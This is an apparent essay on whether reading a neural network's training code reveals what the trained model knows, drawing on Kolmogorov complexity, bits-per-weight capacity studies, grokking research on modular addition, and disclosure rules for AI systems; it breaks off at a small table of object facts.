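Large hand-written models succeed in some fields. In the comments on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, one reader named three: Unity, which simulates moving objects in video games; RenderMan, Pixar's program for computing how light falls on a scene; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the worldwide spread of epidemics. The reader argued that such models are more useful and easier to interpret than learned neural ones, even if no single person understands the whole model. Byrnes agreed that a readable model can be useful, and doubted only that one could be sufficient for AGI.

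These programs work because a few rules cover an enormous number of cases. A simple epidemic model, for example, calculates

new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number who are infectious and N the whole population. The number β (beta) measures how readily the disease spreads. A programmer can write this once and apply it to every city, with census and travel data supplying the populations and the movements between them. Much of what is peculiar about people, such as how often they shake hands or stay home when ill, disappears into β, which researchers estimate from data. The formula is legible partly because it leaves all that out.

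A game engine similarly treats a tire as a shape with mass and friction. It needs no rule about the color of tires, because an artist chooses black when making the game. The engine's programmers wrote the physics, and thousands of artists and designers working on separate games supply the facts about particular objects.

RenderMan can even handle one of the problems that made the color table unworkable. To a first approximation, the light that reaches a camera from a surface is the light falling on the surface multiplied by the fraction it reflects. This rule, applied separately to red, green and blue light, covers every shirt and plate under every lamp, so nobody has to list the color for each combination.

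Working backward from a photograph to the color of an object is much harder. Black rubber reflects about 5 percent of the light that falls on it, and a white wall about 80 percent. In direct sun, at about 100,000 lux (a measure of illumination), the rubber reflects about 5,000 lux. The wall, in an office at 500 lux, reflects only 400. A camera can therefore receive more than ten times as much light from a black tire as from a white wall. The picture alone does not determine the color, since a dark surface in bright light and a pale one in dim light can look identical. People resolve such cases by using the surroundings and what they already know about objects, including that tires are usually black.

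Lillicrap and Kording make a similar distinction between brain functions. They expect people to be good at modeling the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which moves the eyes opposite to the head to keep the view steady, because the relevant part of the world is simple. They think communicating a working model of image recognition is presumably hopeless. Hand-written models also do well where people made the rules themselves, as with a tax code, because someone has already put the knowledge into words. But most everyday knowledge follows no small set of laws, and nobody has written it down.

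### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers should not even try to build in such knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped for a while and satisfied them personally. Then search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook their approach. He expects these two methods to keep outperforming it as computation gets cheaper.

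Sutton also gives a reason that closely resembles Byrnes's. He says programmers should not build in ideas about space, objects and other agents, because these are part of the outside world and "their complexity is endless". Instead, he says, they should build in only the methods that can discover and capture this complexity.

His history is about performance, and he does not discuss whether anyone can read the winning systems. It is also less one-sided than he makes it sound, because programmers can combine built-in knowledge with computing power, at least for a time. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on massive search but judged positions with a hand-tuned function that recognized thousands of patterns.

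The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that successful networks already contain much human knowledge. Convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognizing images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation.

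Brooks thought that networks suffered from the lack of other built-in knowledge, such as knowledge about color. Researchers had made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few pieces of tape on it. Brooks argued that no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real color in almost any light. He suggested that designers build in this ability to judge color, which is called color constancy.

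A small amount of hand-written structure can replace a huge number of examples when it applies to every object, as position and lighting do. This is a good reply to the claim that programmers should build in nothing about the world. Such structure helps much less with facts about particular objects. A network with perfect color constancy could identify a tire in a photograph as black, but it would still need training data to learn that most tires are black.

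## How a short program can produce a complicated model

A network's training code can be short even if its weights store many facts, such as the color of tires, because the network learns those facts from data. Algorithmic information theory, which measures an object by the length of the programs that produce it, can be used to calculate how little of a large model's content comes from the code.

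File size is a poor guide to content. A file that repeats the word "black" a million times takes up 5 megabytes, but a one-line program can print it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and U is the machine or programming language that runs it. For the repeated word, K is at most a few hundred bits. For a record of a million coin tosses, K is almost always close to a million bits. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible records but fewer than 2<sup>999,980</sup> programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record.

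Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. No general method can compute K, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K.

### Where the information in the weights comes from

Running the training code again, on the same data and with the same seed, reproduces the weights. This gives an upper limit on K(weights). Take the shortest programs that output the code, the data and the seed, and put them one after another. The standard definition allows only programs that mark their own ends, so a computer can tell where each one stops. Then add a fixed instruction at the front to unpack everything, run the code on the data and the seed, and print the final weights. The result is a program that outputs the weights, and the shortest such program cannot be longer, so

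K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the general rule behind this: a deterministic process can raise an object's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than the length of its own program, plus a constant.

"Code" here includes the software libraries that the script uses. The run also has to be exactly repeatable. Unless the programmers prevent it, processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and therefore the weights.

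Suppose that a training script takes up 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and that it produces a model with 8 billion weights storing 2 bits of information each. The model then holds 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, and the code can account for at most

80,000 / (1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>,

or 5 parts in a million. The rest has to come from the data and the seed. A seed is usually a short number, like the 42 in microgpt, so nearly all of it comes from the data. Adding 10 megabytes of libraries to the code would raise its share to only half a percent.

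In a very small model, however, the code can take up more bits than the model can learn. At 2 bits each, microgpt's 4,192 weights would store about 8,400 bits, while its 200 lines of code take up about 64,000 bits if the average line has 40 characters.

### How much a weight can store

The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people. They chose each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and put these facts into ordinary English sentences. Because they had made up the facts, they knew that the facts about each person contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They trained networks of different sizes on the biographies and calculated from each network's errors how many bits of fact it had to contain.

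When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, storing ten million biographies with their names would take about 260 million weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, excluding anything a network learns about how the sentences are usually worded. They also checked that the networks could use the facts to answer questions, rather than only reproduce the original text.

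At this rate, two weights could store the color of tires, and about 52,000 could store the typical colors of all 30,000 kinds of object. These figures are averages, so they do not imply that a particular pair of weights stores the color of tires.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, using meaningless text. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. If a network has partly memorized a string, it gives the string a higher probability, so someone with the network can encode the string in fewer bits. If 100 bits are enough, the network supplies the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings, and gave each network more strings until the total stopped rising.

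"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" counts every memorized bit, whether or not anyone could use it to answer a question, which may explain part of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Training may also miss the best possible weights, so the measured figure is a lower limit on what a network could store. Doubling each weight from 16 to 32 binary digits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits stored nothing.

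*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in a similar test on another family of small networks. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. Basareh's team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, a wider range of facts also required a larger table of numbers to represent the people or things involved, and the team counts that table separately. Their result therefore does not show that a whole network can store many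 more bits per weight.

The script would account for a very small share of the information in the 8-billion-weight model under either estimate of storage per weight. An 80,000-bit script would account for about 12 parts in a million at 0.8 bits per weight, and about 3 parts in a million at 3.6 bits. A weight with 16 binary digits cannot store more than 16 bits, however it is trained.

All these experiments measure capacity, the most a network can hold. A model trained on ordinary text may hold less. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much useless text as useful text, networks trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge.

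Finzi and colleagues estimate what a network has actually absorbed by looking at how its loss falls during training. For each example, they take the loss just before the network trained on it and subtract the loss that the finished network has on the same example. They add up the differences. The toy tire model had losses of 1.10 and 0.55 before its two steps and about 0.33 afterward, which gives

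(1.10 − 0.33) + (0.55 − 0.33) = 0.99,

or about 1.4 bits after converting from natural logarithms. Choosing one of three colors takes 1.58 bits, so the estimate is reasonable here. Finzi and colleagues warn that the method is only a heuristic, and that it usually gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method they also tried.

### A complete description that has to be run

Anyone who has the code, the data and the seed already has all the information in the weights. In symbols,

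K(weights | code, data, seed) ≤ c,

where the bar means that the program may use whatever comes after it. By this measure the trained model contains nothing new. But Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs, and someone who has everything needed to produce the weights may be unable to foresee what they will do.

Very small programs can have the same problem. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that a computer updates all at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 rules. One of them, rule 30, is

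new cell = left XOR (center OR right),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from a single 1, it produces these rows:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Working out the next row of a cellular automaton is easy, but Finzi and colleagues describe the result of many steps as intractable to predict with limited computation. They applied several rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving with more computation. All three rules are lists of eight answers, so a program's length doesn't show how easy its output is to predict.

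AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, is a larger example. Its learning algorithm and the rules of chess are both short, so K(weights) is small, even though the weights take up megabytes and the program plays better than any person. Reading the rules and the training code would not reveal its strategies. A long enough computation can turn a short program into a large model without any facts from outside, so the complexity of the world is not the only thing that makes models complicated.

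### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett invented logical depth, a measure that does count running time. An object's logical depth is roughly the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest description. A slightly longer program might run much faster, so Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be.

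A file of repeated words is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity, but it is shallow too, because its shortest description is essentially the record itself, which takes little time to copy. Bennett also proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he called the slow growth law.

AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, meaning that no short program can produce them quickly. The code and the rules of the game are short, but they need thousands of processor-hours to produce the weights. A program that contains a copy of the weights runs quickly, but it is megabytes longer.

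Language models are harder to judge because their training data are so large. At 16 bits each, the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits. Its 5.5 trillion training tokens would take up about ten times as much space, even if compressed to one bit each. A copy of the weights is therefore a shorter description of the model than the code with its data, and much faster to use. The code and data still set an upper limit on K(weights), but the size of the weights file sets a tighter one. Nobody knows whether the shortest description of such a model would also take a long time to run.

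Bennett uses a separate term, "ambitious", for inputs that set off a long computation. These inputs contain no evidence that the computation has ever taken place, and may themselves be shallow. A training script and its data fit this description. Someone who has both may still need weeks of computing time to produce the model.

Depth is not the same as inscrutability, though. A table of winning moves might take years to compute and still be easy to consult.

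### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Some participants in the forum debate about inscrutable AI rely on a stronger mathematical claim, that predictors above a certain level of power cannot be simple. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that takes any finite beginning of a sequence and returns a guess at the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. There is no limit on its computing time, its memory or the number of symbols it sees first. The theorem is:

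The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For every n, a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n must itself have complexity greater than n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or the predictor.

The proof constructs a sequence that makes a given predictor p fail. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier symbols, so p is wrong every time and never learns the sequence. For example, if p guesses 0 at first and afterward repeats the previous symbol, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

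But the sequence is hardly more complex than p, because a program can generate it by running the shortest version of p and reversing each guess. So K(ω) < K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n. Therefore n < K(ω) < K(p) + c, which gives the theorem. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all the sequences of complexity up to n, so the limit is nearly exact.

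Legg then proves that any consistent formal system has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Otherwise a short program could search the system's proofs until it found such a proof and then output the predictor, giving a complex predictor a short description. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices the limit is around 1,000 bits.

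### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The theorem applies only to a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including one built to defeat it. A predictor that has to learn only some complex sequences can be very simple. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, even if the sequence begins with a record of a billion coin tosses. People who cite the theorem in the debate take it to mean that a capable AI has to be complicated, and so cannot be readable, but the theorem doesn't cover an AI that has to learn only some sequences.

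Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each. It then picks the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor is therefore one that nobody could generate in practice, which presumably rules out ordinary text.

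This short predictor is no use as a design for AI, since after 100 symbols it would need about 10<sup>60</sup> steps for a single guess. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for complexity measures that include computing time, so a version of it applies to predictors that have to be fast. But that version still concerns every sequence up to a given level of complexity, and a language model needs to do well only on the kind of text people write.

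It also matters which program counts as the predictor. Training code that keeps learning as new data arrive is a short predictor. Legg's theorem implies that it fails to learn some fairly simple sequence, but it may still do well on ordinary text. Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, accepts that the training algorithm is fairly simple, and applies the theorem to the trained model instead. A trained language model can learn new patterns from its input without changing its weights, and Wyeth points out that this learner is highly complicated.

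The theorem does not explain why the trained model is complicated. Suppose a model sees only the latest k tokens, and a sequence repeats k + 1 zeros followed by a 1. When the last k tokens are all zeros, the next is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. The model's input is the same in both cases, so it keeps making mistakes forever. If k is 128,000, a program that generates the sequence needs only 17 bits to specify k, plus a short fixed part. Without an outside memory, such a model therefore fails to learn even some very simple sequences, so the theorem sets only a very low minimum for its complexity.

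A simpler argument gives Wyeth's side most of what it wants. Suppose a model can reproduce 16 billion bits of facts that do not follow from one another. A short program can question the model and write down its answers, so

K(facts) ≤ K(trained model) + c,

and the trained model must contain about 16 billion bits as well. The same is true of any other way of storing the facts, including a program in a symbolic language. But a high Kolmogorov complexity does not make a store of facts unreadable, as encyclopedias show.

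## What reading the code leaves unknown

The training code, data and seed together determine a model's weights, but someone can have all three and still not understand the model. Philosophers and computer scientists call a system transparent when people can understand it and opaque when they cannot, and they distinguish several kinds of transparency and opacity.

### Kinds of transparency and opacity

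Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person could take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm itself, for example well enough to prove that it always arrives at one particular solution.

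The toy model that completes "tires are ___" has all three kinds of transparency. Anyone can do its arithmetic on a calculator, each weight is the score for one color, and training in small steps brings its probabilities to the proportions in the data. A large language model has none of the three, and other systems have only some. In a table of typical colors for 30,000 objects, for example, every entry has a plain meaning, but nobody could keep the whole table in mind. Lipton argues that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, which fits the experience with Cyc. He also warns that a labeled weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age.

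The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency that apply to any complex program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program follows as a whole. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Someone who reads the training code of Olmo 3 gains structural transparency about its training. A full record of the training run, including rounding and hardware faults, would add run transparency. Even with both, the reader would not know what procedure the trained model follows to get from "tires are" to "black".

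Florian Boge's *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) distinguishes not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned. Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes learning opacity from prediction opacity. Suppose a model completes "The tires on her new bicycle are" with "red". Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns led it to that word. Learning opacity is not understanding how and why training produced weights that behave this way. Most research has addressed prediction opacity, while Stein and Raidl's paper seeks to explain learning opacity.

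### Why full access may not be enough

Stein and Raidl compare training to natural systems such as the weather. The weights are the state of the system, the update rule determines how the state changes, and the training data are the environment. A meteorologist can measure the atmosphere only roughly and has to approximate its behavior with a model, but a researcher with the training code, settings and data already has a complete and accurate description of how the weights will change.

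But Stein and Raidl think understanding also requires some ability to predict the main features of what will happen without doing the whole calculation, and to steer the process toward a desired result. For example, an engineer would like to know before a training run whether the loss will fall quickly, slowly or not at all. Stein and Raidl give three reasons why this is hard.

Stein and Raidl's first reason is that small differences at the start can grow. They illustrate this with a formula biologists use for animal populations, x′ = 4x(1 − x), where x is this generation's population as a fraction of the maximum and x′ is the next generation's. A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996. In a neural network, the method for drawing the random starting weights matters more than their exact values. Stein and Raidl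 cite experiments from 2010 by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, in which changing the range of the starting weights altered the error rate by up to 12 percentage points. They also cite work from 2015 by Kaiming He and others at Microsoft, in which a network trained successfully with one method of drawing the weights and made no progress with another.

Training also involves feedback. The gradient for each weight depends on all the other weights, so each update to the weights changes the gradients for the next update. According to Stein and Raidl, this may be why nobody has found a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change. Researchers therefore generalize from experiments, but they tend to favor their own method in the design, measure only performance, and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold.

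The third reason is that training depends on the data, including their order. Networks that learn to classify shapes can do better if they see squares and circles before more varied rectangles and ellipses. In one experiment, researchers made an invisible change to a single training image, and the trained model gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of the learning process, not from a lack of access, and that some of it may be impossible to remove. But feedback and dependence on data do not make a system opaque on their own. In the toy tire model, each score's step depends on all three scores, and the result depends entirely on the data, but anyone can foresee where training will end. Lipton gives the example of linear models, for which mathematicians can prove that training leads to a unique solution. The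 altered image is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated which change would do the most damage, so its effect was predictable, although not by eye.

### Has later practice solved the problem?

The evidence on starting weights is old, and engineers now understand the failure from 2015 well. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with 0, which on average removes half of the squared signal. The older method of choosing starting weights made no allowance for this. The average squared signal therefore halved at every layer, and after 30 layers it was

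(1/2)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 1 / 1,000,000,000

of its original size, too small to learn from. He's team doubled the variance of the starting weights to compensate. Their method is now a ready-made option in the standard software libraries, and many later designs also rescale the signals between layers. Someone who reads the training code of a deep network can check for this mistake before running anything.

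Training a language model has become fairly reliable too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Only two runs, both at the largest size, had clearly unusual results, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

These runs do not fully answer Stein and Raidl, because all 50 used settings already known to work. The seeds changed the starting weights but not the method for drawing them. An engineer with a new architecture might still have to find good settings by trial and error. Nobody could have told from the code which two runs would go wrong, either, because all ten runs of that size used the same code. Still, engineers greatly reduced the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe while keeping gradient descent. This counts against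 their suggestion that removing the sensitivity would fundamentally change how such systems learn.

### A task with almost no world in it

If networks are hard to read only because the world is complicated, a network that learns something simple should be easy to read. Researchers have tested this with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The expression (a + b) mod p means the remainder after dividing a + b by p. A programmer can write the whole task in one short line, with no exceptions to handle.

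Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. From the dimensions they give, the network had about 227,000 weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could store about 450,000 bits, and the answers to the training pairs take up only about 26,000. The network could easily memorize them, and at first it did. It soon got every training pair right but most other pairs wrong. It began to get nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

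The weights looked like any other table of numbers, but Nanda's team worked out the algorithm they carry out. It has four steps:

1. The network places each number on a circle. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, and does the same with b. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
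3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower if c is wrong.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

Suppose the network has to add 100 and 50 modulo 113, which gives 37. At frequency 14 alone, 37 scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4. Several frequencies therefore separate the right answer from the wrong ones much better than one does.

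Nanda and colleagues tested this account. They found regular waves throughout the network, and a single frequency explained most of the behavior of 433 of its 512 neurons. Accuracy did not change when they replaced those neurons' outputs with the formulas they had worked out. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, and removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the weights and a formula, because the formula correctly predicted the effects of changing the network.

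Nanda and colleagues could also follow how the algorithm developed. For the first 1,400 steps the network memorized. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 the circular algorithm formed, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly improved. In the next few thousand steps the memorized answers faded, because the training code included weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking weights the network does not need. The same code and data therefore produced a network that memorized or one that added, depending on when training stopped. They could explain the change afterward, but they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

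### Other algorithms for the same sum

Networks that learn modular addition do not all use the algorithm that Nanda's team found. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found at least two algorithms. They call the one from Nanda's network the Clock. It multiplies signals using attention, the mechanism in a transformer that controls how much each part of the input contributes. When Zhong's team fixed attention at a constant value, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

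The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or slice of the pizza, the point is nearest to. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10 on a clock, because their halfway point is the center, where all the slices meet. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

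Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually and found a sharp change from the Pizza to the Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Attention strength and width both appear in the training code. Either algorithm can reach perfect accuracy, so testing only the answers would not reveal the difference. Many networks used neither method in a recognizable form. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Zhong's team left the other networks for later study.

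Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that they are two versions of one strategy, which resembles a method from number theory for finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that the groups have in common. McCracken's team found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. A reader can therefore understand the general strategy without knowing the differences between the two versions, though those differences would matter for predicting which sums a network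 will get wrong.

### Why training finds circles

The training code for these networks does not mention circles or cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed mathematically that such features can follow from the training objective. They define the margin as

margin = the smallest value, over all pairs, of (score of the right answer − highest score of a wrong answer).

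If the loss includes a very small penalty for large weights, the weights that minimize it come close to having the largest margin for their size. Morwani's team proved that, for a simple network with one hidden layer, every solution with the largest margin has weights that form waves. Each neuron uses a single frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other weights would also give the right answer for every pair, but with a smaller margin.

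The theorem applies to a simplified network trained on all the pairs with an unusual penalty. It predicts that the network uses every frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, but the transformer that Nanda's team studied used five. The theorem therefore explains why waves appear, but only partly explains which ones appear.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still described the training process as much less well understood than the finished algorithms. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) proposes that a simple network acquires its frequencies one at a time, in separate steps. He, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) how the seed affects the result. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest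 and best aligned grows much faster than the others, until the neuron uses only that one. Someone with the code and the seed could therefore compute the starting weights and predict which frequency each neuron will learn.

He and colleagues also show that 2,048 numbers with known meanings can describe a network's 23,552 weights. Each neuron has 46 weights, 23 for the input and 23 for the output, and both sets form waves. Four numbers describe these waves: the frequency, the height of each wave, and the position of the input wave, which also sets the output wave's position.

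These studies show that a trained network can be hard to read even when it has little to learn about the world. Modular addition involves almost no facts, but experts still needed a great deal of work to read the method the network had learned. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument, since he claims only that a complicated world is enough to make a system hard to read. But his critics can fairly say that learning by gradient descent made the network harder to read than the task required.

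The experts did succeed, however, partly because modular addition is so simple that there was a short rule to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this kind of research assumes, without proof, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. The success with modular addition supports that assumption in one case. Everyday facts don't follow from a short rule, so even a perfect account of a language model would have to list them.

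### The same code with another seed

Changing the random seed produces a different model, but it changes nothing in the training code that a reader would normally care about. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about a training procedure from claims about one model it produced. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. Research on a single copy cannot show whether a result comes from the procedure or from that copy's seed.

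Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At the end of training, models of the same size with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular choices, two such models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7. But accuracy and information about grammar developed at similar times whatever the seed.

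All these models were small, and their answers were often guesses. Larger models may give matching answers more often, especially on familiar facts. Two models with different seeds might both complete "tires are" with "black" but give different answers about the tires on a new bicycle. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text, so the figures do not separate the two effects.

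### What an inspector could find out

An inspector who wants to know what a model has learned about tires could answer different questions depending on what the developer hands over:

| Question | Code only | Code and data | Code, data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does training change the weights? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the training text mention black tires? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does this model complete "tires are" with "black"? | No | Only by training it again | Yes, by running it |
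| How does the model arrive at "black"? | No | No | Only with further research |

The code alone would still reveal, for example, the size of the network, the goal of training and any filter that a programmer wrote to block certain answers. An inspector who also had the data could search it for private information or count the sentences about tires. To reproduce the actual model, the inspector would also need the seed, the exact settings and a lot of computing power. Researchers can predict some results from the code and data without a full training run.

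An inspector who has the weights can run the model on any input, change any number inside it and observe the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell, but add that such access still does not amount to understanding.

Existing disclosure rules treat code, weights and data differently. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. They don't have to release all the data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The runs that van der Wal's team compared suggest that such a system could have equivalent test scores and still answer many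 individual questions differently.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives regulators access to source code only as a last resort. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, regulators can first ask for the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. This clause does not mention weights, but a separate provision lets the outside bodies that certify some of these systems examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, again only after other methods have failed. With a neural network, an inspector who has already seen the data would usually learn more from the weights, or from running the model, than from the training code, even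 though source code would be the natural thing to demand for a conventional program.

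## What can be predicted from code and data together

Someone who has both the training code and the data can work out more than they could from either alone. Lillicrap and Kording's advice to put the learning process first looks strongest in a few simple cases where researchers have calculated what a network will learn, and in what order, without looking at its trained weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a small network that learns facts about objects, such as that a canary can fly.

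The network has two layers of weights. The first turns an object into a list of hidden numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a score for each property:

scores = W₂W₁x

Here x is a list with a 1 for the given object and a 0 for every other object, and W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error, which pushes the scores toward 1 for properties the object has and toward 0 for the rest.

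### A network that learns about tires and coal

The same method works for a smaller set of facts:

| | tire | coal | banana | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rolls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| burns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| peels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
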